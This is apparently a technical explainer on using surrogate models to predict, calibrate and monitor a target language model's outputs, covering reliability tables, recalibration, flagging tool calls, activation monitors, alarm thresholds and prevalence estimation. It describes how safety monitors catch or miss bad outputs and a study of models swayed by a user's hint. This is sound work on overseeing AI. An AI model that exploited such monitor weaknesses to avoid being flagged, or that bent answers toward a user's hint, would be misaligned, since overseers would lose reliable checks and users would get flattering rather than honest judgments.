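In ordinary classification the grouping term is hard to measure, because each case has one outcome and nobody knows its true probability. *Beyond calibration* (2022) is about estimating it, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a high-capacity reference model in place of the unknown probabilities. The term is easier to measure for a surrogate, because the target defines the true probabilities. If the interface doesn't return them, two runs of the target per prompt are again enough. Among prompts with the same reading, the covariance of the two outcomes equals the variance of P. In the example, both runs are refusals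 for 12.5% of prompts. If every prompt had a refusal probability of 0.255, this would happen for 6.5% of them. The difference, 0.060, is the grouping term.

### The reliability table

To check calibration to the target, the operator draws prompts at random from live traffic, records the surrogate's reading for each, runs the target once and notes whether the event occurs. Sorting the prompts into bins by their readings gives a reliability table. In a hypothetical audit of 10,000 prompts it might look like this:

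| Readings | Prompts | Mean reading | Events | Event share, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 8,000 | 0.005 | 72 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 1,200 | 0.05 | 84 | 0.070 ± 0.014 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 600 | 0.25 | 162 | 0.270 ± 0.036 |
| Above 0.50 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.700 ± 0.064 |

This surrogate underestimates the event's probability by almost half in the lowest bin and overestimates it in the highest. Between 0.10 and 0.50, the difference is within the margin of error. To check instead whether confidence matches correctness, the operator would have a trusted judge mark the answers, then compare the share of correct ones with the stated confidence.

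The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the prompts. For this table it is 0.8 × 0.004 + 0.12 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 0.009. For rare events, the ECE is small almost regardless of how good the surrogate is, so an error below one percentage point is not enough to show that the surrogate is well calibrated. If the target misbehaves once in a thousand outputs, a surrogate that always predicts zero has an ECE of only 0.001. The operator should therefore check the ratio of actual to predicted events in each bin as well as the difference.

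ECE also depends on the bins. If the operator merged all four bins above, the ECE would drop to 0.005, because the overestimates at the top would cancel part of the underestimates below. Bins with very few cases inflate the ECE, because random variation looks like miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated surrogate with readings of 0.5 would have an expected ECE of 0.12 with 10 cases per bin and 0.013 with 1,000. Busbridge and colleagues use 21 bins of equal width, which suits next-token confidence but would put every event probability below 0.048 in the same bin. For rare events, bins whose limits rise by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, are more informative. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point to isotonic regression, described below, as a more stable alternative to choosing bins by hand.

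The number of cases needed depends on the event share and the precision required. For a bin in which the event share is about 1%, a 95% margin of half a percentage point requires

1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500 cases.

A margin of a tenth of a point requires about 38,000 cases within the bin. If only 2% of traffic falls in that bin, a random audit would need about 76,000 prompts to collect about 1,500 cases. But the surrogate produces a reading for every prompt before the target runs, so the operator can draw the 1,500 prompts directly from the bin.

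If the operator can read the target's event probability, the audit can average those probabilities instead of counting events. Busbridge and colleagues use a similar measure for next tokens, comparing the teacher's average confidence with the student's within each bin of the student's confidence. Averaging probabilities can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If the target's probabilities within the 1% bin have a standard deviation of 0.01, about 16 prompts give the same half-percentage-point margin as 1,500 yes/no outcomes. But if the target always produces the event on 1% of the prompts and never on the rest, averaging doesn't reduce the number needed, and a sample of 16 would probably contain none of the prompts that produce the event.

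### Recalibration

A recalibration method replaces each reading r with a corrected value g(r). Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that fitting g on the surrogate's training data can make calibration look better than it is, so the operator fits it on audit cases that the surrogate did not see in training. The operator should hold back some of the audit cases to test the result.

**Intercept shift.** The simplest correction adds a constant to the log-odds of every reading, chosen so that the average corrected reading equals the event rate in the audit. For the surrogate that gives 0.091 where the average should be 0.255, the log-odds have to rise from −2.30 to −1.07, a shift of 1.23. The method assumes that the surrogate's log-odds are wrong by the same amount everywhere. This holds exactly if, for example, the surrogate is otherwise perfect but the operator made event cases ten times as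 common relative to other cases in its training data, which raises every log-odds by log 10. In other cases, the shift corrects the overall rate, but individual readings may still be miscalibrated.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a constant T, which is separate from the temperatures used in distillation and in the live service. It assumes that the surrogate is overconfident or underconfident by the same factor everywhere. A reading of 0.5 never changes, and a T above 1 moves all others towards it. With T = 2.14, a reading of 0.091 becomes 0.255, as it does under the intercept shift, but the two methods disagree elsewhere. A reading of 0.90 falls to 0.74 under temperature scaling and rises to 0.97 under the intercept shift. An operator whose audit covers only low readings can't tell which method is right for high ones.

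**Platt scaling** fits a slope and an intercept by logistic regression of the audit outcomes on the log-odds. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each reading with the share of cases in its bin where the event occurred. Platt scaling consistently performed best. The readings in that study were estimates of how confident a model's wording sounds, and the outcome was whether its answer was right, so the ranking may differ for a surrogate's event probabilities.

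**Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never decreases. It sorts the audit cases by reading and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher readings has a lower event share. Each reading's corrected value is the event share of its final group. The method assumes only that a higher reading does not mean a lower event probability, so it can fit errors of many shapes, but it needs more data than a method with one or two parameters. It also assigns exactly zero to all readings below the lowest one at which an event occurred in the audit. For a rare event, these readings could make up most of the traffic, and the forward KL would be infinite if the target could produce the event there.

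**Conformal thresholds.** Conformal methods give a guarantee about a set of cases without correcting the probability. For example, the operator can collect 99 prompts on which the event occurred and set a threshold at the tenth-lowest reading. A new event case from the same distribution then has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, even if the surrogate is badly calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that such guarantees may be lost when someone reduces the set to a single number.

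### Why recalibration cannot separate prompts

Each corrected reading depends only on r, so two prompts with the same reading before correction also have the same reading after it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that the best possible correction replaces r with c, which removes the reliability term and leaves the grouping term unchanged. For the surrogate that gives 0.091 to both prompts, perfect recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.190, which is still 0.060 higher than the faithful surrogate's score. A conformal threshold doesn't help either, because both prompts fall on the same side of any threshold.

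To tell the prompts apart, the operator has to give the surrogate more information or capacity, or "train a new model", as earlier work cited in *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) advises. Fitting separate corrections for different kinds of traffic can also help, because the correction then uses information besides the surrogate's reading.

Zhang and colleagues' overconfident models are an example of this limit. On-policy distillation pushed Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on tool-use tasks close to 1, but the model was right only 67.6% of the time, with an ECE of 0.321. An operator could remove nearly all of this calibration error by reporting 0.68 for every answer, but no recalibration could restore the lost differences in stated confidence between right and wrong answers.

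Zhang and colleagues changed the training labels instead. They sampled several answers from the student for each training question, checked which were right, and trained the student to state the share of correct answers as its confidence. The ECE fell to 0.228, and the share of pairs in which the correct answer had the higher confidence rose from 8.5% to 55.5%. About eight answers per question were enough. These labels train a model to predict its own success. For a surrogate, the corresponding label is how often the target produces the event when given the context it will have in deployment.

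The improvement also carried over only partly to new tasks. Qwen3-8B trained this way on tool use had an ECE of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 after standard distillation. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem for agents, which act over many steps. If a reliability estimate calibrated on a teacher's histories is applied to a student's, the student's small errors lead to situations that the calibration data did not cover, and the mismatch can grow with the number of steps. According to the same paper, researchers have largely not tested whether calibration survives distillation into smaller agents.

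### Ranking and calibration with mismatched proxies

A surrogate can be poorly calibrated and still rank cases well, and any correction that strictly preserves the order of its readings leaves the AUROC unchanged. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) measured both calibration and ranking when a different model stands in for the target. They sampled 50 answers to each of 3,000 questions from their target, LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model that answers questions about images. The target and six other models, none of them fitted to the target, then scored the same answers.

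The UMPIRE score combines two quantities. U, the semantic volume, measures how widely the answers are spread in the scoring model's embedding space. Q is the average of one minus the probability that the scoring model gives each answer. A high score indicates that the target's main answer is probably wrong, so the experiment concerns calibration to correctness. Lau and colleagues first rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 without labels, then applied Platt scaling using labels for 20% of the questions.

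| Scoring model | AUROC | ECE, rescaled without labels | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.875 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.863 | 0.112 | 0.030 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.845 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0.033 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 0.840 | 0.171 | 0.052 |
| BakLLaVA-v1 | 0.840 | 0.206 | 0.040 |

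Switching from the target to a proxy hurt calibration much more than ranking. The AUROC fell by at most 0.036, while the ECE without labels rose from 0.026 to as much as 0.206. Using labels for 600 questions removed most of this increase, though every proxy's calibration error stayed above the target's. The smaller model from the target's family was almost as good as the target on both measures, which is encouraging for operators who can start from such a model.

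The ranking held up largely because every proxy took the target's own answers as input. U, which measures how much those answers vary, had an AUROC between 0.859 and 0.863 on its own with all six proxies, and its ECE without labels stayed between 0.039 and 0.044. Q depends on the proxy's probabilities and was much less stable. When the target scores its own answers, Q estimates the chance that two of its answers differ. Lau and colleagues show that with a proxy, Q instead estimates the chance that an answer from the target differs from one by the proxy. If the target always answers "bus" and the proxy would write "a bus" 60% of the time, Q is at least 0.6 even though the target's answer never varies.

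With four of the six proxies, the combined score ranked answers worse than U alone. Lau and colleagues recommend using proxies mainly for ranking, but that advice applies only when several of the target's answers to each question are available. A surrogate that replaces this sampling must rely on its own probabilities, as Q does. With BakLLaVA-v1, the worst proxy for Q, the AUROC of Q alone fell from the target's 0.876 to 0.724, and its ECE without labels rose from 0.065 to 0.560.

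## Using the surrogate to flag single outputs

An operator can also use a surrogate to decide which of the target's replies or tool calls someone should check before they take effect. This requires a suspicion score for each output and a threshold for flagging it.

### Four scores for one output

The first possible score is the log-likelihood of the output, log q(y|x). Because the text already exists, the surrogate can score it in a single pass (teacher forcing). If the surrogate is a faithful copy of the target, a low likelihood means that the output is unusual for the target, but if it is an unrelated model, a low likelihood means that that model would probably have written something else. Longer texts have lower likelihoods, so operators usually average over tokens, but the average can hide a single bad token. In a 200-token output, a token with probability 0.001 lowers the average log-likelihood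 by only 0.035 nats. Scoring only the tokens that matter, such as the values in a tool call, avoids this.

A wrong value can also have a high likelihood because it is a common default. Zhao and colleagues correct for this with request-PMI (pointwise mutual information), which is the value's log-probability with the user's request in the surrogate's input minus its log-probability without it. Suppose a customer asks for a price in euros and the agent enters "USD". The surrogate might give "USD" a probability of 0.30 with the request and 0.90 without it. A probability of 0.30 is not alarming by itself, but the request-PMI is −1.10, which means the request makes "USD" less likely. If "EUR" has a probability of 0.65 with the request and 0.04 without it, its request-PMI is +2.79.

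Entropy measures the surrogate's uncertainty about a prompt and is the same whichever output the target produces. High entropy can indicate that a prompt is difficult before the target answers, as in Semantic Self-Distillation, but entropy can't be used to distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt.

For a yes/no verdict, the operator shows the surrogate the prompt and the output, asks whether the output is correct, and divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The verdict covers the output as a whole, so it can miss one wrong detail.

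### An open model's confidence for a closed one

The idea of using an open model's probabilities as confidence scores for a closed model goes back to *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023). GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, and the confidence it stated in words was coarse, at 0.9 for half of all questions. On 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers paired GPT-4's answers with confidence scores from Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model.

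The score was Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, so it did not depend on GPT-4's answer. It could work only by identifying hard questions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the two models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.39. For the smaller Llama 2 13B, the correlation with GPT-4 was 0.19.

Using Llama 2's confidence to separate right from wrong answers raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.65 to 0.66 for GPT-4. Combining it with GPT-4's stated confidence gave 0.70. Nearly all of that gain remained when Llama 2's confidence had a weight of only 0.1%, which was enough to rank the many answers for which GPT-4 had stated the same confidence.

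### Scoring tool calls and code

Zhao and colleagues score the actions of agents, which they call actors. Their five actors are two sizes of a closed frontier model, one open-weight frontier model and two sizes of another open-weight model. The scorers are mostly Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B, which are not fitted to the actors. Each scorer reads the actor's context, tool descriptions and proposed action. The tests cover function calls (BFCL, xLAM and NESTFUL), simulated apps (AppWorld), shell commands (NL2BASH), programming problems and database queries. Running the action or comparing it with a reference shows whether it is correct, so the labels do not depend on a judge model.

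The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the closed model's actions are correct, with Qwen3-32B as the scorer. A dash means the score was not available for that kind of action.

| Test | Verdict | Likelihood | Request-PMI | Actor's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL v3 | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
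| NESTFUL | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| BFCL, required value withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |
| BFCL, risk of wrong function | 0.592 | – | – | 0.624 |
| xLAM | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.710 |

The verdict works best when the action is right or wrong as a whole, and the likelihood works better when the main risk is that particular values are wrong. On NESTFUL, the likelihood correlated with the accuracy of the values at 0.41, compared with 0.02 for the verdict. When the actor may have chosen the wrong function, comparing the probability of its choice with those of four alternatives raised the AUROC to 0.681. An operator who doesn't know which kind of error to expect can average the rankings from the verdict and the likelihood. This average was never more than 0.019 below the best available score, while always using the same single score gave results up to 0.18 below it. But the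 operator needs some labelled cases first, because on some tasks the wrong action is more fluent than the right one, so a high likelihood suggests an error.

The advantage over the actor's stated confidence is small overall, at 0.022 AUROC across five datasets. It is largest where actors judge themselves badly, as on the hard coding problems described earlier. On xLAM, request-PMI beat the stated confidence of the three open-weight actors by 0.07 to 0.28. The verdict only tied with the stated confidence of the same three actors on BFCL, and it also tied on database queries (0.733 against 0.715). Part of the advantage comes from reading probabilities instead of asking for a score. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's stated score with the probability of its verdict, the AUROC rose by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets.

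The other baseline was resampling, which draws five calls from the actor and measures how often they agree. For the closed models, which nearly always repeat themselves, agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.77 for the scorer's likelihood-based scores. For the second open-weight family, which varied more between samples, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and no score or combination of scores clearly beat it.

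The 14- and 32-billion-parameter scorers produced about equally good likelihood scores, but the larger one gave better verdicts in six of nine comparisons. The smaller one took 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call on a single GPU and can run while the tool executes.

A flag can also go back to the agent so that it can reconsider. Zhao and colleagues appended the combined score to each tool result. Success on NL2BASH rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, while random numbers in place of the score gave 44.0%, which was not significantly better than no number. On AppWorld, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers did equally well at 72.7%. The score gave the agent new information on NL2BASH because wrong shell commands often return plausible output with no error message, whereas failures on AppWorld usually produce one.

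The method is unsuitable when the agent fails by leaving out a necessary action, because there is no call to score. Zhao and colleagues exclude the tau2-bench tests from their main results partly for this reason. Scores for whole tasks are also less reliable than scores for single calls. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), one baseline scores a long agent run by the average likelihood of its final action under a surrogate. This baseline appeared well calibrated but was near chance at separating successes from failures. Any score that stays close to the average success rate would show the same pattern.

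### Why a second opinion is not a copy

Suppose an agent would make the same wrong tool call in 95 of 100 runs on a prompt. A faithful surrogate gives that call a probability of 0.95, while an outside scorer like those of Zhao and colleagues should give it a low score because it judges whether the call is correct. The low score is useful for stopping the call, but it would badly underestimate how often the agent makes it.

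A perfect copy of the target should be poor at catching the target's confident mistakes. Testing this doesn't require building a copy, because a perfect copy would give every output the same likelihood as the target does. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compares a model's likelihood for its own answers with a second model's likelihood for them. It reports perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher for less expected text. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers for four pairs of models.

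| Dataset | Target | Outside model | Target's own perplexity | Outside model's perplexity | Outside model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | OLMo-7B | Qwen-7B | 0.599 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
| GSM8K arithmetic | Llama-1B | Qwen-7B | 0.531 | 0.652 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA, with context | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.875 |
| TriviaQA, without context | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.625 |

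A perfect copy of OLMo-7B would thus be little better than chance at finding OLMo-7B's mistakes on the exam questions. On trivia questions, a perfect copy of Llama-3-8B would be better than Qwen-7B at finding Llama-3-8B's mistakes, because Llama-3-8B often had low confidence when it was wrong. Copying the target more closely makes a surrogate worse at finding only those mistakes that the target makes with high confidence.

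Such mistakes are common in some settings. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 difficult science questions ten times each. It gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten runs on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those consistent answers were wrong. A perfect copy of the model would give most of these wrong answers a high probability. Other models can help identify them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that, among the 5% of responses on which a model's own uncertainty was lowest, other models disagreed more with the wrong responses than with the right ones.

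These results don't show that any small model can provide a useful check. In the pairs that Gorbett and Jana single out, the outside model was always more accurate than the target, while a small surrogate is usually less accurate than the large model it monitors. However, they found that the size of this gap hardly mattered on the exam questions. They also found that asking the second model directly whether an arithmetic answer was right worked much worse than using its likelihood, although asking directly often worked best for Zhao and colleagues. Size may explain the difference, since Gorbett and Jana's second models had at most 8 billion parameters.

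An operator who wants both to predict the target's behaviour and to catch its confident mistakes therefore needs two scores. The conflict disappears if the surrogate is fitted to the judge instead of the target, because a closer fit then usually improves the flags.

### Access to the target's own computations

A monitor that reads the target's hidden states might detect errors that an outside model cannot. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a question whether a target would answer it correctly. Some classifiers read the target's hidden states, and others read those of a different model given the same question. Across the full test sets, reading the target's hidden states gave no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs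 of difficulty in one model also predicted errors in another.

Ashuach and colleagues then evaluated the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, using the target's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. On mathematics, it still gave no advantage. The researchers suggest that the factual advantage reflects which facts each model has memorized. An outside model can therefore learn to predict most of a target's errors if the operator has correctness labels for that target, but it is weakest on the facts that only the target gets wrong.

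*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that predicts behaviour instead of correctness. Four open target models with 12 to 32 billion parameters read accounts of personal disputes, along with a hint from the user favouring one answer, and decided whether the writer was in the wrong. The monitor had to predict whether the target would have answered differently without the hint. It was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the target had answered and could read all the target's stored internal states.

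For comparison, Oldfield and colleagues trained other monitors on states from rerunning the same model on a changed input. They paraphrased the text, put the whole conversation into one message, or added a system prompt. All the monitors had to predict the model's behaviour in the original run.

| Input to the monitor | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 to 0.98 |
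| Same text in one message | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Same text with an added system prompt | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.87 to 0.91 |
| Difference between the target's log-probabilities for the two answers | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The original computations outperformed the best rerun by at most 0.014 AUROC. The advantage was often larger on accounts where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. The log-probabilities of the two answers, which require no hidden states, did nearly as well overall but were much less reliable on those accounts.

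An operator should expect a larger loss than this from replacing the target with a surrogate. Every rerun used the target's own weights, so the experiment measures only the value of having the exact original computations. A small surrogate has neither those computations nor the target's weights. The tasks also had only two possible answers and no written reasoning.

Operators who can't see hidden states can still get information from the target by asking it questions. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, asked a model follow-up questions about its answer and trained a linear classifier on the probabilities of its responses. The classifier sometimes predicted correctness better than linear classifiers that use the model's internal states. The method requires labels and further calls to the target, so an operator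 might reserve it for outputs that a surrogate has already flagged.

### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the operator needs an audit sample of outputs from live traffic, each marked as good or bad. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for monitors that compute a new safety score at every step of an output and raise an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. A good output therefore counts as a false alarm if its lowest score is below the threshold.

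Suppose the sample contains 999 good outputs and the operator will accept false alarms on 5% of good outputs. Conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1)/(999 + 1) ≤ 0.05,

where k is the number of these 999 outputs that it flags. The threshold may therefore flag up to 49 of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average over possible samples, but an unlucky sample can still give a threshold with a higher rate. A stricter method requires an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate to stay below 5%. With 95% confidence and an exact binomial bound, the threshold may flag only about 38 of the 999, so the monitor also catches fewer bad outputs. The operator can use the same two methods on a sample of bad outputs to limit the share that the monitor misses, and then has to accept whatever false-alarm rate results.

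Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with e-valuators, which train a separate classifier for each step and combine the scores in a sequential statistical test. The tests covered step-by-step mathematics by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, attempts by testers to draw harmful replies from a model, and a set of harmful single replies. The methods kept false alarms below the chosen limit, except that one version of the e-valuator exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Neither approach consistently caught more bad outputs, but the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution in the mathematics tests.

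The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of statistical method. On Mistral's solutions, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a model trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong answers, while Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. A perfect copy of Mistral would produce the same token probabilities, so using them would also catch about half.

### How many alarms are real

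A limit on the false-alarm rate applies to good outputs, and doesn't tell the operator what share of alarms will be false. That share also depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of bad outputs and raises false alarms on 5% of good ones, and 1% of all outputs are bad. For 100,000 outputs, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
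| Good | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,550 | 94,450 | 100,000 |

Only 600 of the 5,550 alarms are real, or about 11%. If bad outputs make up 0.1% of traffic, the share falls to about 1%. On a benchmark where half the outputs are bad, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Bad outputs are often common on benchmarks (actors got 31% of the BFCL calls wrong in one test by Zhao and colleagues), so the share of real alarms on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in a live service. The AUROC does not help either, because it doesn't depend on how common bad outputs are.

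If 1% of outputs are bad and the monitor catches 60% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.6% for half of its alarms to be real. To check a rate this low, the operator needs a large sample of good outputs, since 1,000 of them would contain only about six false alarms.

A monitor with 11% real alarms can still be worth running if a slower check follows. Sending the 5,550 flagged outputs to a slower judge takes about an eighteenth of the work of judging all 100,000. If the judge flags 90% of the bad outputs it receives and 5% of the good ones, the final alarms include 540 bad outputs and about 248 good ones, so 69% are real. This assumes that the judge is no more likely to be wrong about good outputs that the surrogate flagged than about other good outputs. If the two models tend to flag the same harmless outputs, the share of real alarms will be lower. The judge also can't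 catch the 400 bad outputs that the surrogate missed, because it never receives them.

The alarm rate is also a poor estimate of how often the target misbehaves. In this example, the monitor flags 5.55% of outputs when only 1% are bad. Correcting this estimate requires an audit sample that includes outputs the monitor did not flag.

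## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

An operator may also want to know what share of a target's outputs show some behaviour. Suppose a trusted judge would find unsafe advice in 2% of outputs but is too slow to check them all, so the operator runs a surrogate of the judge on every output instead. The surrogate flags 70% of the outputs that contain unsafe advice and 0.5% of those that don't.

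The surrogate therefore flags 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.89% of outputs. Over a million outputs, the 95% margin of error is 0.03 percentage points, so the operator would report a rate between 1.86% and 1.92%. That interval excludes the true rate of 2%, and reading more outputs would narrow the interval without removing the bias. The bias is only 0.11 percentage points here because the misses (0.60% of outputs) and the false flags (0.49%) nearly cancel, but it changes with the true rate. If the true rate were 4%, the surrogate would flag 3.28%, and if it were 0.5%, the surrogate would flag 0.85%, so the operator can't measure the bias once and keep subtracting it.

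The operator could instead ignore the surrogate and have the judge read a random sample of outputs. This estimate is unbiased, but with 2,000 audited outputs its margin of error is 0.61 percentage points. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches, so errors in the surrogate affect the width of the interval but do not bias the estimate.

### The difference estimator

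Let f be the surrogate's reading for an output, which may be a yes/no flag or a probability, and let y be the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. The corrected estimate is

estimated rate = (average of f over all N outputs) + (average of y − f over the n audited outputs).

The first term is the surrogate's own estimate, and the second is the audit's estimate of its error. The expected value of their sum is E[f] + E[y] − E[f] = E[y], the true rate, for any f, however inaccurate or badly calibrated. Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues note this and extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using the predictions of any machine-learning model.

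The audited outputs must be a random sample of the traffic whose rate the operator wants to know. They must also be cases that the surrogate did not see in training, as with recalibration, or the audit would understate the correction. For operators with too few labels to split between training and auditing, Zrnic and Candès (2023) describe a method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* and find that it consistently gives more precise results than splitting the labels. None of these methods corrects errors in the judge's verdicts, so those errors carry over into the estimate.

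The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √[Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n].

In the example, the surrogate and the judge disagree on 1.09% of outputs, so Var(y − f) is about 0.0109, while Var(y) is 0.0196. With 2,000 audits, the margin falls from 0.61 to 0.46 points. The operator could instead keep the margin at 0.61 points and audit about 1,110 outputs, 44% fewer. Running the surrogate on 100 million outputs instead of one million would still leave the margin at 0.46 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit.

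The estimator works in the same way as a control variate in simulation, a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has a known average. Rearranged, the estimate is

(average of y in the audit) + (average of f over all outputs − average of f in the audit).

Suppose the audit of 2,000 outputs finds 50 unsafe ones instead of the expected 40, a rate of 2.50%. The surrogate flags 47 of the audited outputs, or 2.35%, compared with 1.89% of all outputs. The audit sample evidently contains more unsafe outputs than usual, so subtracting the 0.46-point difference between the two flag rates lowers the estimate to 2.04%.

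### Weak surrogates and the tuned weight

A weak surrogate can make the interval wider than the audit alone would. Suppose another surrogate catches only 50% of the unsafe outputs and falsely flags 2% of the others. It disagrees with the judge on 2.96% of outputs, which is more often than the behaviour occurs, so y − f varies more than y does and the margin rises to 0.75 points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ:

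estimated rate = (average of y in the audit) + λ × (average of f over all outputs − average of f in the audit).

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and the interval is narrowest at

λ* = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)].

In practice, the operator estimates the weight λ* from the audit. In large samples, the tuned interval is never wider than the interval from the audit alone, but a small audit with few events gives an uncertain estimate of the weight.

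| Estimate from a million outputs and 2,000 audits | Surrogate catches 70%, falsely flags 0.5% | Surrogate catches 50%, falsely flags 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone | 1.89% ± 0.03 (biased) | 2.96% ± 0.03 (biased) |
| Audit alone | ± 0.61 | ± 0.61 |
| Difference estimator | ± 0.46 | ± 0.75 |
| Tuned weight | ± 0.43 | ± 0.56 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight for yes/no flags. When N is much larger than n, it is the share of flagged outputs that are really unsafe minus the share of unflagged outputs that are really unsafe. This is 74.1% − 0.6%, or about 0.73, for the first surrogate and 33.8% − 1.0%, or about 0.33, for the second. If the difference is below one half, the untuned estimator does worse than the audit alone.

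By this measure, a useful alarm may add very little to a rate estimate. In the earlier example, only 11% of the monitor's alarms were real. With that monitor, the untuned estimator would more than double the width of the interval. With the best weight, about 0.10, the monitor would reduce the number of audits needed by only 6%.

### Correcting with error rates

An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the audit to estimate the surrogate's catch rate and false-flag rate, and then solves for the true rate:

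estimated rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate)/(catch rate − false-flag rate).

With the correct error rates, the example gives (0.0189 − 0.005)/(0.70 − 0.005) = 0.02. But a random audit of 2,000 outputs contains only about 40 unsafe ones from which to estimate the catch rate. Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of 0.60 percentage points, barely smaller than that of the audit alone. They prove that in large samples this estimator has a higher variance than the difference estimator unless the surrogate is perfect.

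The older method is still useful when the proportion of unsafe outputs differs between the audit and live traffic, as long as the surrogate's two error rates are the same in both. An operator could then deliberately include more unsafe outputs in the audit, which the difference estimator given above does not allow. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals for this kind of correction and a procedure for dividing the labelled sample among types of response. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the same two error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

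Chen and colleagues compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' replies. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. For the audit, they used a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 for each pair of models. Across 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals based on the judge alone never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. In others they nearly always did, because the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

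The tuned estimator's intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. The untuned estimator's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96. However, by the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give an interval no more than about 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing. In most of the six combinations, the judges were only modestly better than chance at predicting the human vote.

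### How many audits a surrogate can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this is a limit of the data and that no better formula would overcome it. If the audit is random and the surrogate gives yes/no verdicts, no unbiased estimator can reduce the number of audits by more than a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²),

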